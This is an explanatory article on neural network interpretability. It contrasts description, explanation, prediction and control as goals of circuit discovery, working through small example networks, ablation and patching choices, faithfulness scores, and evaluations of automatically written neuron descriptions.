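# Description, explanation, prediction and control as distinct goals of neural network interpretability

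## What interpretability looks for and what an affordance is

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a computer program in which many simple numerical units pass values to one another. Its designers choose how the units are arranged and how the network is trained. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, which can run to billions in a large network, until its outputs fit the training examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. A trained network may translate letters or write working code even though nobody, including its builders, can explain how it does so.

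Mechanistic interpretability, which some researchers call inner interpretability, relates a network's internal workings to its behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives on a stated set of inputs. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) lists four goals for this work: description, explanation, prediction and control. Progress on one of these goals is not necessarily progress on the others, even though all four can be called "understanding".

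### Units, weights and activations

The plainest kind of network is the multi-layer perceptron. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, define it as a sequence of layers in which every unit has a connection to every unit of the next layer and none to the units of its own. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever value passes along it. A unit adds up the weighted values that reach it, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the unit's activation on that input. If *h*ᵢ stands for the list of activations in layer *i*, the rule is

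*h*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ₋₁*W*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ), with *h*₀ = *x*,

where *x* is the input, *W*ᵢ holds the weights and *b*ᵢ the biases. In the hidden layers, those between input and output, *f*ᵢ is max(0, *z*): it leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. At the output a step function turns the total into 1 or 0. The weights stay the same once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

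Multi-layer perceptrons also sit inside transformers, the architecture of large language models, so results about them have some bearing on those much bigger systems.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. Four hidden units follow. Units h1, h2 and h4 each copy a (weight 1 from a, weight 0 from b, bias 0), and h3 copies b. The output is 1 when

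h1 + h2 + 2·h3 − h4 − 2

is above 0, and otherwise 0. There are only four possible inputs, so one table covers the network's entire behaviour:

| a | b | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h1 + h2 + 2·h3 − h4 − 2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the network computes "a and b". The third row lands exactly on zero, which makes the words "above 0" matter: if a total of zero counted as 1, the same weights would compute b alone. (The general definition in the 2024 paper does count zero as 1. Under that rule, a bias of −2.5 in place of −2 gives back the table above.)

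This network uses more units than it needs to compute "and". A single output unit with weight 1 from each input and a bias of −1 would be enough. The redundancy is deliberate. Three hidden units, h1, h2 and h4, carry the same value, but h4 lowers the total while the other two raise it. On ordinary inputs, h1 + h2 − h4 equals a, so the whole sum simplifies to a + 2b − 2. This simplification holds only if nobody interferes with the hidden units.

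### Circuits, features and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a network's units together with the connections among them. A circuit that stands in for the small network must keep both inputs and the output unit, but it can include any number of the four hidden units, from none to all four. That gives 2⁴ = 16 possible circuits.

A feature is a unit, or a direction in activation space, that a researcher takes to represent one property of the input. The researcher may be wrong about this. Activation space has one axis for each unit of a layer, and a direction in it is a fixed mixture of units, such as equal parts of h1 and h3. Barez and Wu's survey describes early work in which researchers inspected single units of language-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. It also describes older work on distributed representations, where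 one concept spreads over several units, so a feature need not correspond to a single unit.

Three operations let a researcher interfere with a unit while the network runs:

- To ablate a unit is to remove it, or to replace its activation with zero or an average. Zero-ablating h3 means that the output unit works from h1 + h2 − h4 − 2. The average of h3 over the four inputs is 0.5, so mean ablation would use that figure instead.
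- To clamp a unit is to fix its activation at a chosen value whatever the input is. Zero ablation is the special case in which the chosen value is 0.
- To patch a unit is to give it the activation it had on another input. One runs the network on a = 1, b = 1, records that h3 is 1, then runs it on a = 1, b = 0 and puts the recorded 1 where h3 would have been 0.

The choice among these interventions matters. Adolfi and colleagues relay an existing criticism of zero ablation, that zero is a somewhat arbitrary value and may misrepresent what a unit does in its normal surroundings. Patching partly addresses this criticism, because the network itself produced the patched value on some input. But patching can still combine values that never occur together in the network without intervention, as in the example just given, where h3 is 1 while b is 0.

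### One question for each goal

Suppose a woman can look inside the neural network that sorts her e-mail. If she points at one unit and asks, "What does this part respond to?", she wants a description. If she asks, "Why did my sister's message land in the spam folder?", she wants an explanation, which has to connect something inside the network with that outcome. If she asks, "Will her next message land there too?", she wants a prediction, which will be right or wrong regardless of the reasoning behind it. If she asks, "How do I make the filter let her through?", she wants a way to control the network.

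Control here means only changing a network's behaviour by acting on its internals. The woman could also ask her sister to write differently, or add her sister's address to a list of exceptions outside the network. Either might solve her problem without any knowledge of what goes on inside the filter.

The questions look separable even in this simple example. Someone who has watched the filter for a month may predict its outputs fairly well without being able to explain any of them. A technician who zeroes units one at a time until the sister's message gets through has gained some control over the filter, perhaps without knowing what that unit did. But these are intuitions about an imaginary filter, and they may not hold for real networks.

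### Where the list comes from

Adolfi and colleagues note that mechanistic understanding is a contentious topic, and they don't try to settle what it is. Instead, they ask what sort of object an interpretability method should produce. They answer that it should allow people, in some limited sense, to "describe or explain succinctly" and to "control or predict precisely".

Adolfi and colleagues want something short that is still good for exact work, and a small circuit is their leading candidate. The complete network predicts its own output perfectly, since anyone can run it, but it is hardly succinct, and a one-line summary may well be false.

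The wording also pairs the goals, and the pairing carries over into the table where they match circuits with uses. That table has eight rows, one for each main kind of circuit or query, and two columns of uses, headed "Description / Explanation" and "Prediction / Control". Four of the rows, in paraphrase, show the pattern:

| What the researcher has | Description / Explanation | Prediction / Control |
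|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit (gives the network's output when run alone) | Which units are enough to cause the behaviour? | Run the circuit by itself. If it has no spare units, ablating any one breaks it. |
| Circuit robustness | How much redundancy supports the behaviour? | Ablating any set of units below a certain size leaves the behaviour intact. |
| Patched circuit | Which units drive the behaviour in a given input context? | Patching the units changes behaviour on the inputs of interest. |
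| Gnostic neurons (units that respond to one concept) | Which units respond preferentially to the concept? | Edit the concept, or guide what the network generates. |

The left-hand column consists mostly of questions, and the right-hand one mostly of things that happen when somebody intervenes, so the layout separates knowing from doing fairly well. But each column contains different kinds of entry, because the layout does not separate description from explanation, or prediction from control. On the left, the gnostic neurons entry concerns what some units respond to, not their effect on the output, while the sufficient circuit entry is about causes. On the right, the robustness entry is a forecast that nothing will change, while the patching entry is a recipe for making something change. The slides Adolfi and colleagues used to present the work at ICLR have a similar mix. They list all four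 affordances among the contributions, and then show the circuits under the heading "Circuits for explanation and control".

The goals can also be paired differently from the columns above. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) borrows the philosopher Carl Craver's distinction between phenomenal and explanatory models. A phenomenal model captures a system's input-output behaviour, and can describe and predict it well without explaining anything. An explanatory model has to identify the parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. Craver's distinction therefore groups description with prediction and separates both from explanation. Vilas and Adolfi, who co-wrote the circuit paper, had set out this standard a year before that paper in the position paper *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*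 (2024), where a mechanistic explanation details the parts, operations, organisation and causal relationships that produce a phenomenon.

The columns were probably merged for convenience, not to claim that the paired goals are identical. Still, the table is not evidence that there are four goals instead of two. The distinctions between description and explanation, and between prediction and control, must be argued for separately.

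### Affordances

An affordance is something a person can do with an interpretability result, such as answer a question or carry out an intervention. A list of units is of little use by itself. If a researcher also knows that these units, run alone, give the network's output on a certain input, she can run them in place of the network on that input and say which units were enough to produce the output. If she knows only that the units become active whenever a text mentions Paris, she can say what they respond to, but she can't yet justify a claim about what the network would do without them.

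The formula a + 2b − 2 from the small network illustrates the same point. It is shorter than the original sum and gives the right output on all four inputs. Someone can use it to predict the network's output from a and b, but not the effect of ablating h2, because h2 does not appear in it. Many networks with different hidden units share this formula.

Stating results in terms of affordances also lets researchers see where those results fall short. Adolfi and colleagues note that the circuits that current search methods find often lack the affordances researchers expected, such as an effect on behaviour. Stating results this way allows for compromise too, because a weaker circuit may still support the particular use someone needs when the ideal one is infeasible to find.

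### Explanations that people can query

An affordance is of little use if it exists only in principle. An explanation would not help, for example, if answering each question with it took a century of computing. Adolfi and colleagues therefore ask that circuits and similar objects be "efficiently queriable", citing the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins for background.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, set two conditions for a model to explain a natural system. It must give a mechanistic account of causal relationships in that system, and it must be intelligible, by which they mean "cognitively manipulable". People must be able to work out what the explanation implies, either directly, as with a picture, or with tools that let them query it efficiently, for example by changing some aspect of the model and seeing what else changes. Cao and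 Yamins suggest that an explanation of a complicated mechanism can become tractable at an intermediate level of description that organises the low-level facts around the behaviour being explained. A small circuit is one candidate for that level, though they are thinking mainly of functional descriptions.

Cao and Yamins's main illustration is V1, an early area of the visual cortex whose cells respond to edges in an image. A short formula with one parameter for an edge's frequency and another for its orientation roughly describes these cells. Anyone who can read the formula can tell, without running a simulation, that removing some orientations from the model will make it worse at detecting edges of those orientations. Deep networks trained to recognise objects predict V1 activity substantially better than the formula does, but Cao and Yamins concede that the networks are much harder to think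 with.

They also allow that neural networks may have no compact summary, either of how behaviour depends on the input or of how it changes when someone disturbs the mechanism. They suspect this is why sceptics call such models unintelligible. To get around this, they ask why a system has the form it has, given the task that shaped it. That is a legitimate kind of explanation, but it does not identify the units responsible for a particular output, which is the goal of a search for circuits.

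Efficiency matters both in finding a circuit and in querying it afterwards. Adolfi and colleagues (2024) stress the first step, arguing that if a trained network contains insights, extracting them has to be feasible with real-world resources. A person can try all sixteen circuits in the small network by hand, but a network with a hundred hidden units would have 2¹⁰⁰ circuits, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to try. A cleverer search might still exist, but to find out, a researcher first has to define exactly what the search is for.

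## How a goal is written as a precise query

The instruction "Find the circuit for this behaviour" can be read in several ways. For the small network on the input a = 1, b = 1, where it outputs 1, the answer could be {h1, h3}, h3 alone, or the whole network, and each is right under some reasonable reading. The readings differ over which inputs the circuit must get right, how large it may be, whether it may contain spare units, whether it runs alone or inside the network, and what value replaces each removed unit.

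A query settles these matters in advance by stating exactly what the searcher receives and what she must return.

### The template

Adolfi and colleagues write their queries from a template with blanks for coverage, size and minimality. Their basic example, the bounded local sufficient circuit, reads in plain words:

Given: a multi-layer perceptron M, an input x, and a whole number u no larger than the number of units in M.

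Return: a circuit C with C(x) = M(x) and |C| ≤ u, or a report that none exists.

M(x) is the network's output on x, and C(x) is the output of the circuit when run alone on x. "Bounded" refers to the limit u, and "local" refers to the given input.

Small edits produce the other versions. A global query deletes x from the first line and requires C(x) = M(x) for every possible x. An unbounded query deletes u, and an optimal query requires a sufficient circuit of the smallest possible size. The bounded and unbounded versions can also have "minimal" inserted before "circuit", which brings the total to ten queries about sufficient circuits alone. A sufficient circuit is informative only if the query restricts its size or requires it to be minimal, because otherwise the searcher can return the whole network, which always agrees with itself. Two of the ten queries are trivial for this reason.

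Each query also comes in several forms. A search query returns a circuit, a decision query returns yes or no depending on whether such a circuit exists, and a counting query returns the number of such circuits.

### The sufficient circuits of the small network

When a = 1 and b = 1, all four hidden units of the small network have activation 1. Their output weights are 1 for h1, 1 for h2, 2 for h3 and −1 for h4. Hidden units outside a circuit contribute nothing, so the circuit's total is −2 plus the output weights of the hidden units in it. The output is 1 only if those weights add up to more than 2.

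Without h3 the best available sum is 1 + 1 = 2, which is not enough, so every sufficient circuit contains h3. That unit supplies 2, and the others must add something above 0. Either h1 or h2 will do, and so will both together. If h4 joins, it takes away 1, so h1 and h2 must both be there to make up for it. This leaves four sufficient circuits out of sixteen:

| Circuit | Total | Output | Units whose removal changes the output |
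|---|---|---|---|
| {h1, h3} | 1 | 1 | h1, h3 |
| {h2, h3} | 1 | 1 | h2, h3 |
| {h1, h2, h3} | 2 | 1 | h3 |
| {h1, h2, h3, h4} | 1 | 1 | h1, h2, h3 |

The first two circuits are minimal, because no proper subset of either is sufficient. They are also minimum, because no single hidden unit is sufficient. So with u = 1, the correct answer to the query is that no such circuit exists, and with u = 2, there are two correct answers. (These sizes count only hidden units. Adolfi and colleagues also count the input and output units, which every circuit must keep, so their sizes would be larger by three.) Because h3 belongs to all four circuits, {h3} is a necessary circuit.

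The query gives no reason to prefer {h1, h3} over {h2, h3}. Adolfi and colleagues point out that such redundancy can make sufficient circuits easier to find but also leaves researchers with competing explanations of one behaviour.

### Which inputs the circuit has to cover

The choice of a = b = 1 matters because all sixteen circuits are sufficient on the other three inputs, including the circuit with no hidden units. The network outputs 0 on those inputs, and no choice of hidden units can raise the total above 0. The minimum sufficient circuit on a = 1, b = 0 is therefore the empty circuit. This answer is correct, since the bias of −2 is enough to keep the output at 0, but it gives no information about how the network processes a or b.

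Those three inputs rule out none of the four circuits in the table, so all four are also globally sufficient if inputs can only be 0 or 1. If inputs can also take values in between, the circuit {h1, h2, h3} can fail. On a = 1, b = 0.1, the network's total is 1 + 0.2 − 2 = −0.8, so it outputs 0, while the circuit's total is 2 + 0.2 − 2 = 0.2, so it outputs 1. They disagree for any b above 0 and up to 0.5, so an arbitrarily small change to an input on which the circuit was right can make it wrong. The circuit {h1, h3} also matches the network on the original four inputs, but it stays correct on all the others because its total always equals the network's.

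In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) wrote a query that covers a region around each listed input. It requires the outputs of the circuit and the network to differ by no more than a tolerance δ at every point in the region, which software for verifying neural networks can prove. They then compared two ways of searching for circuits in image classifiers. One checked agreement on sampled inputs, and the other removed a component only when the software could certify the result. On a classifier of handwritten digits, 19.2% of the circuits from the sampling search stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the certified circuits did, by construction, and they were only a little larger, averaging 15.8 units against 12.6. These networks are small by current standards, and verification is still limited for the largest models.

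Nobody can list every possible input to a language model, so researchers usually choose a type of sentence to cover. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, a much-studied example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, that identifies which of two people receives something. If a sentence begins with Mary and John going to a store and continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification and generated its sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. The part they found, called a circuit, covers only this family of sentences, and claims about it have to be tested before they are extended to other English sentences.

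A later test suggests that such coverage can be narrow. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections, found on one variant of the task and tested on others. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A score of 1 usually means full agreement, and if it does here, the circuit was poor even on the sentences it was found on. The figures are therefore weak evidence about good circuits, but they show that a score means little unless we know which inputs produced it.

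### How small, and in what sense minimal

A circuit can satisfy a size limit without being minimal. The circuit {h1, h2, h3} meets the limit u = 3 even though one of its units is unnecessary. A minimal circuit might still be far too large for anyone to read if every part is necessary.

Minimality also comes in degrees. Hadad and colleagues arrange four of them in order of strength and illustrate them with a toy network built on "exclusive or", written ⊕. The result of x₁ ⊕ x₂ is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1, so anything combined with itself gives 0. The network has inputs x₁ and x₂ and six components:

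v1 = x₂, v2 = v3 = x₁, v4 = v5 = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v6 = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

Its output is v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ v3 ⊕ v4 ⊕ v5 ⊕ v6. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v4 and v5, and v6 is always 0, which leaves x₂. Call a circuit faithful here if it gives x₂ on all four inputs. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful, and one can count by hand how many of them meet each standard:

| Standard | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example | Circuits that meet it |
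|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is a breaking point | {v1, v6} | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Every component is a breaking point | {v1, v2, v3} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No proper subset is faithful | {v2, v4} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere is smaller | {v1} | 1 |

In {v1, v6}, removing v1 destroys the output but removing v6 changes nothing, so the circuit is only quasi-minimal. In {v1, v2, v3}, removing any one component makes the output wrong. Without v2, for instance, the output is x₂ ⊕ x₁. But v2 and v3 can be removed together, because they only cancel each other. The circuit {v2, v4} needs both components to compute x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, but it is still twice the size of {v1}. Subset-minimal corresponds to what was called "minimal" in the small network, and cardinally minimal to "minimum".

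The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, which the paper gives as an example of a merely quasi-minimal circuit, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. Adding v6, which does nothing, would make the circuit quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

A quasi-minimal circuit may contain any number of idle units, but it is still useful because its user knows at least one place where an ablation will break it. Adolfi and colleagues, who introduced quasi-minimality for neural networks, require the searcher to return a circuit C together with a breaking point v, such that C(x) = M(x) but C without v gives a different output.

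A locally minimal circuit can fail to be subset-minimal only because adding units to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. If adding units never did this, a property called monotonicity, every locally minimal circuit would be subset-minimal. To see why, suppose that monotonicity holds and that a circuit C has a faithful proper subset. Adding back all but one of the missing units would keep the subset faithful. C would therefore stay faithful if that one unit were removed, so C would not be locally minimal.

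But sufficiency is not monotonic in general. In the small network, {h1, h3} is sufficient on a = b = 1, but adding h4 brings the total to exactly 0, so {h1, h3, h4} is not sufficient. Wang and colleagues found parts of GPT-2 small that also work against a behaviour, consistently pushing the model away from the correct name.

### Alone or inside the network

The sufficient-circuit query runs a circuit by itself, which in a perceptron is equivalent to setting everything outside the circuit to zero. A query can instead test units within the whole network, and the answers may differ. On a = b = 1, ablating h1 from the whole network brings the total to 1 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 0, so the output changes to 0 and h1 looks indispensable. But {h2, h3} gives the right output without h1, because the circuit leaves out h4's negative contribution.

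To test a circuit in context, researchers keep the rest of the network running and give the removed units a stand-in value. Wang and colleagues used average activations because zero can be a poor choice when later parts of a network may rely on a unit's average as if it were a fixed bias term. Replacing an activation with its average over a set of inputs removes information that varies across them, such as which name appears, but preserves what they share, such as the fact that a name appears.

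The set of inputs to average over is therefore a separate choice. One name occurs twice in every original sentence, so an average over those sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which is a large clue to the answer. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which lack that clue.

On the small network one can work out how much the stand-in value matters. Keep the input a = b = 1, let the units in the circuit have their real activations, and vary only what the other hidden units receive:

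| Value given to removed units | Sufficient circuits | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, or their values on a = 0, b = 0 | 4 | {h1, h3} and {h2, h3} |
| Their average over the four inputs, 0.5 | 8 | {h3} |
| Their values on a = 1, b = 0 | 8 | {h3} |
| Their values on a = 0, b = 1 | 8 | {h1} and {h2} |

In the third row, h1, h2 and h4 are already 1 on a = 1, b = 0, so replacing them changes nothing, and the output depends only on whether h3 keeps its real value. In the last row, h3 is 1 in any case, and something in the circuit has to carry the value of a. The stand-in values decide which contrast the circuit has to account for. With the third row's values, it has to account for why the output differs from its value on b = 0, and with the last row's, why it differs from its value on a = 0. With averages, even {h1, h2} is sufficient, though it contains nothing that reads b, because the average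 already supplies half of h3's activation.

None of these answers is wrong, and the same holds for real circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested published language-model circuits and found that their scores were highly sensitive to such details. They conclude that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit, because the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

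They count six choices behind any ablation. The value is one of them, and the others are:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, attention heads (components that move information between words) or single neurons;
- whether to replace a component's output everywhere it goes, or only along one connection or path;
- whether to do so at every word of the input or at particular ones;
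- whether to spoil activations in a normal run, or to restore good ones in a run on an altered input;
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found no two that agreed on all six. Even tests with the same purpose can differ. To show that a circuit is enough, a researcher may run the network on the normal input and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run it on an altered input and restore only the circuit. In the second version, the restored signal can leave the circuit through connections that don't belong to it, so some of the effect attributed to the circuit may come from elsewhere in the network.

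Instead of choosing a single value for the removed units, Hadad and colleagues define a patching-robust circuit as one that stays within the tolerance for any activations of those units that the network can produce on some input in a stated region. They then tested circuits that a search had found using one fixed value. Of the circuits found with zeros, between 38% and 58% were robust, depending on the image dataset. With averages, the range was 33% to 63%, and averages did better than zeros on only two of the four datasets. Averaging therefore did not reliably produce more robust circuits in this experiment, though it may be easier to justify than zeroing.

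Covering all the values also partly restores monotonicity. A unit added to a circuit takes its real activation, and if the circuit already passed with the unit at that value, it still passes. The proof further requires that any mixture of possible activations is itself possible. The small network does not meet this condition, because h2 and h4 always have the same activation. If mixtures are allowed anyway, a removed h2 can be 0 while h4 is 1, and {h1, h3} no longer passes. Only {h1, h2, h3} and the whole network still pass. The stronger guarantee therefore requires a larger circuit, to handle a combination that the network never produces by itself.

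### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Many researchers judge circuits by three criteria that Wang and colleagues set out in 2022. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains all the nodes the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones.

Faithfulness is a specific form of sufficiency. It covers a family of sentences, runs the circuit inside the network with averages replacing the other components, and uses a score for the degree of agreement instead of the strict equation C(x) = M(x). Minimality belongs to the ladder of standards, but its verbal definition fits locally minimal and subset-minimal circuits equally well. For example, it doesn't settle whether v2 is irrelevant in {v1, v2, v3} when v2 can be removed only if v3 is removed too.

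The sufficient-circuit query does not require a circuit to be complete. On a = b = 1, {h2, h3} is sufficient but leaves out h1, which the network uses, since removing h1 changes the output. Looking for such omissions requires removing the circuit and testing what the rest of the network can still do.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows how current work turns faithfulness and completeness into numbers. Let m be some measure of the output, m(M) its value for the full model, m(C) its value when everything outside the circuit has its average activation, and m(∅) its value when everything does. Averaged over the inputs,

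faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Completeness is the same fraction, calculated after averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, because without the circuit the model should do no better than with everything averaged out.

On the small network, let m be the output unit's total on a = b = 1, with each ablated hidden unit set to its average of 0.5. Then m(M) = 1 and m(∅) = −0.5. For {h1, h3} the total is 1 + 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 − 2 = 1, which gives a faithfulness of 1. If instead h2 and h4 keep their activations while h1 and h3 are averaged, the total is −0.5 and completeness is 0. Both scores are perfect, but {h1, h3} omits two active units, h2 and h4, whose contributions cancel, and ablating h2 alone changes the network's output. The circuit {h3} scores only 0.67 on faithfulness, although its output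 is correct, and {h1, h2, h3} scores 1.33, so a higher score is not always better. These scores measure how much of a total a circuit recovers on average, and finding out which ablations matter requires a separate query.

Wang and colleagues also found cancelling and standby parts in the original study. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, some of which copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated those heads, others that had not been copying the name started to do so. Which parts count as "used for the task" therefore depends on what the experimenter has already removed. The circuit did much better than a simpler faithful one, but it failed the hardest of the researchers' tests.

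### Finding a circuit and questioning it

Logicians long ago separated the time it takes to find an object from the time it takes to answer questions about it, in work known as knowledge compilation. They translate a set of logical statements once, in advance, into a form that makes many later questions quick to answer. Even a slow translation can save time overall if there are enough questions.

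*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen forms for writing logical statements by how compact they are and which operations they support in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the form's size. For example, the statement that at least one of twenty switches is on can be written as a formula with twenty symbols joined by "or", while a list of every arrangement that makes it true needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 rows. Counting the rows of such a list gives the number of arrangements, but no polynomial-time method is known for counting them from formulas of this general type (groups of conditions joined by "or").

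However, some forms are longer than others without supporting any additional questions. Some of the most useful forms are also, as Darwiche and Marquis remark, unsuitable for people to read or write. Such forms would not work for someone who wants a description or an explanation, but they might be acceptable to someone who wants predictions from a machine.

The guarantees on a circuit can be seen as work done in advance. Suppose a researcher has a sufficient circuit with twenty hidden units and wants to know which groups of them she could ablate without changing its output. If she knows the circuit is subset-minimal, she already knows there are none. If she knows only that it is sufficient, she has over a million groups to consider, and without monotonicity the result for one group may not determine the result for another. If she knows it is quasi-minimal, she knows that ablating the breaking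 point alone would change the output, but she must test the other groups.

Guaranteeing the result makes the search much slower. On the handwritten digits, the certified search by Hadad and colleagues took about 612 seconds on average, while the search that used samples took a third of a second. Once certified, the circuit doesn't need to be re-tested at new points in its region.

Darwiche and Marquis also separate queries, which return information and leave the theory unchanged, from transformations, which return a changed theory. A form can be good for one and bad for the other. Ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no tests taken in a fixed order, permit fast counting, but no method can quickly eliminate several variables from them at once. Decomposable formulas, in which parts joined by "and" share no variables, permit fast elimination but not fast counting,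 unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. These results are about logical formulas and do not carry over directly to neural networks. But the distinction resembles the one between predicting a network's output and altering it, and gives some reason to doubt that a single kind of circuit is best for both.

### Which choices matter for which goal

Darwiche and Marquis advise listing the operations one needs and then picking the most compact form that supports them. For circuits, this means starting from the goal. Adolfi and colleagues match types of circuit with uses but don't rank the individual choices by goal. The definitions above suggest a ranking.

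A description of what a unit responds to requires both inputs that should activate it and inputs that should not. It removes nothing from the network, so it needs no stand-in values. An explanation of one output can be local, but any spare unit it includes would be wrongly credited with a role in producing that output. The stand-in values determine which contrast it explains. Prediction requires little besides coverage, and even the whole network, including spare units, can be used to predict. Control takes place inside the running network, and the value a person puts into a unit is the intervention itself. Minimality matters less for control, because one unit known to have the desired effect may be enough.

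| Choice | Description | Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Strict: include inputs on which the part should stay inactive | Can relax: one input may do | Strict: include the new inputs | Strict: include the inputs to change and those to leave alone |
| Size | Strict: small enough to read | Strict: small enough to follow | Can relax, apart from the cost of running it | Can relax: any set a person can act on |
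| Minimality | Can relax | Strict: subset-minimal if possible | Can relax | Can relax: one known breaking point may do |
| Alone or in the network | Does not arise: nothing is removed | Strict: the answers can differ | Can relax if the outputs match | Strict: in the network |
| Stand-in value | Does not arise | Strict: it sets the contrast | Can relax if the outputs match | Strict: it is the intervention |

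## Description: saying what a part of the network responds to

A description is a short, true statement of what a unit or feature does. For example, "active whenever a is 1" describes h1 in the small network, and anyone can check it by observing h1 on the four inputs. It doesn't explain why the network gives a particular output, so it can be checked without looking at the output.

Neuroscientists have long been interested in gnostic neurons, or grandmother neurons, which are single cells that respond to only one thing. Adolfi and colleagues describe the search for similar neurons in artificial networks as one of the oldest questions in interpretability, and they formulate it as a query.

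### The gnostic neuron query

Given: a multi-layer perceptron M, two sets of inputs X and Y, a whole number k, and a threshold t.

The output is either a set of at least k units, each with an activation of at least t on every input in X and below t on every input in Y, or a report that no such set exists.

This query doesn't refer to the network's output. Each unit also passes or fails on its own, so the searcher doesn't need to try combinations of units.

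To look for units that detect a, we let X be the two inputs with a = 1 and Y be the two with a = 0, and set t to 0.5. The hidden units h1, h2 and h4 pass, but h3 fails because it is 0 when a = 1 and b = 0. With k = 3 the answer is {h1, h2, h4}, and with k = 4 there is no answer.

The choice of Y matters as much as the choice of X. If X contains only a = b = 1 and Y only a = b = 0, all four hidden units pass, and a researcher might wrongly describe h1 as detecting a and b together. Adding a = 1, b = 0 to Y rules out h1, h2 and h4, and then adding a = 0, b = 1 rules out h3.

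The description "detects a" is always true of h1, h2 and h4, but the three units don't all affect the output in the same way. When a = 0 and b = 1, the output unit's total is 0, so the network outputs 0. Clamping either h1 or h2 at 1 raises the total to 1 and switches the output to 1, while clamping h4 at 1 lowers the total to −1. Someone who chose a unit by this description to make the network act as if a were 1 would therefore have a one in three chance of pushing the output the wrong way. Adolfi and colleagues mention that a variant of the query could also require that intervening on a unit affects behaviour.

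### Scoring a description in words

Large models have far too many units for people to describe by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, based on text that activated each neuron. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on a set of excerpts, then calculating the correlation between the predicted and actual values. They called the descriptions "explanations", as many later papers do, although each one covers only what a neuron responds to.

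A high score turned out to be weak evidence that a description was right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 neurons from the 1,700 or so whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They treated each description as standing for a set of strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001" and "the year before 2002". If the description is right, the neuron is active on the strings in that set and on no others.

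The researchers tested both halves of that claim. They built test sentences from words and phrases that GPT-3.5 had supplied to fit each description, and on average the neuron was active on 64% of those sentences. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and the description covered only half of them. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was inactive on one occurrence of "Thursday" but active in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron that scored perfectly on both tests would be a gnostic neuron for the strings tested.

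The original scores did not reflect these errors because they came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five with its highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to "2000" alone but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong, but the error shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 contains it, the chance of finding the error is about 0.05%. Similarly, someone who checked the careless description of h1 only on a = b = 1 and a = b = 0 would find a perfect correlation.

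The wording of a description can also be ambiguous. One description reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium than English. The gnostic neuron query avoids the problem by requiring the researcher to list X and Y, though someone still has to decide which inputs belong in them.

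### Testing a description by intervention

A unit can respond to a concept that the network doesn't use, or uses for something unexpected. Huang and colleagues patched activations to test whether GPT-2 XL used the concepts its neurons responded to. They illustrate the method with a model that completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Suppose one neuron carries the year. If a researcher records that neuron's activation on the same prompt with the year 2000 and patches it into the run on 2023, the model should answer 2001.

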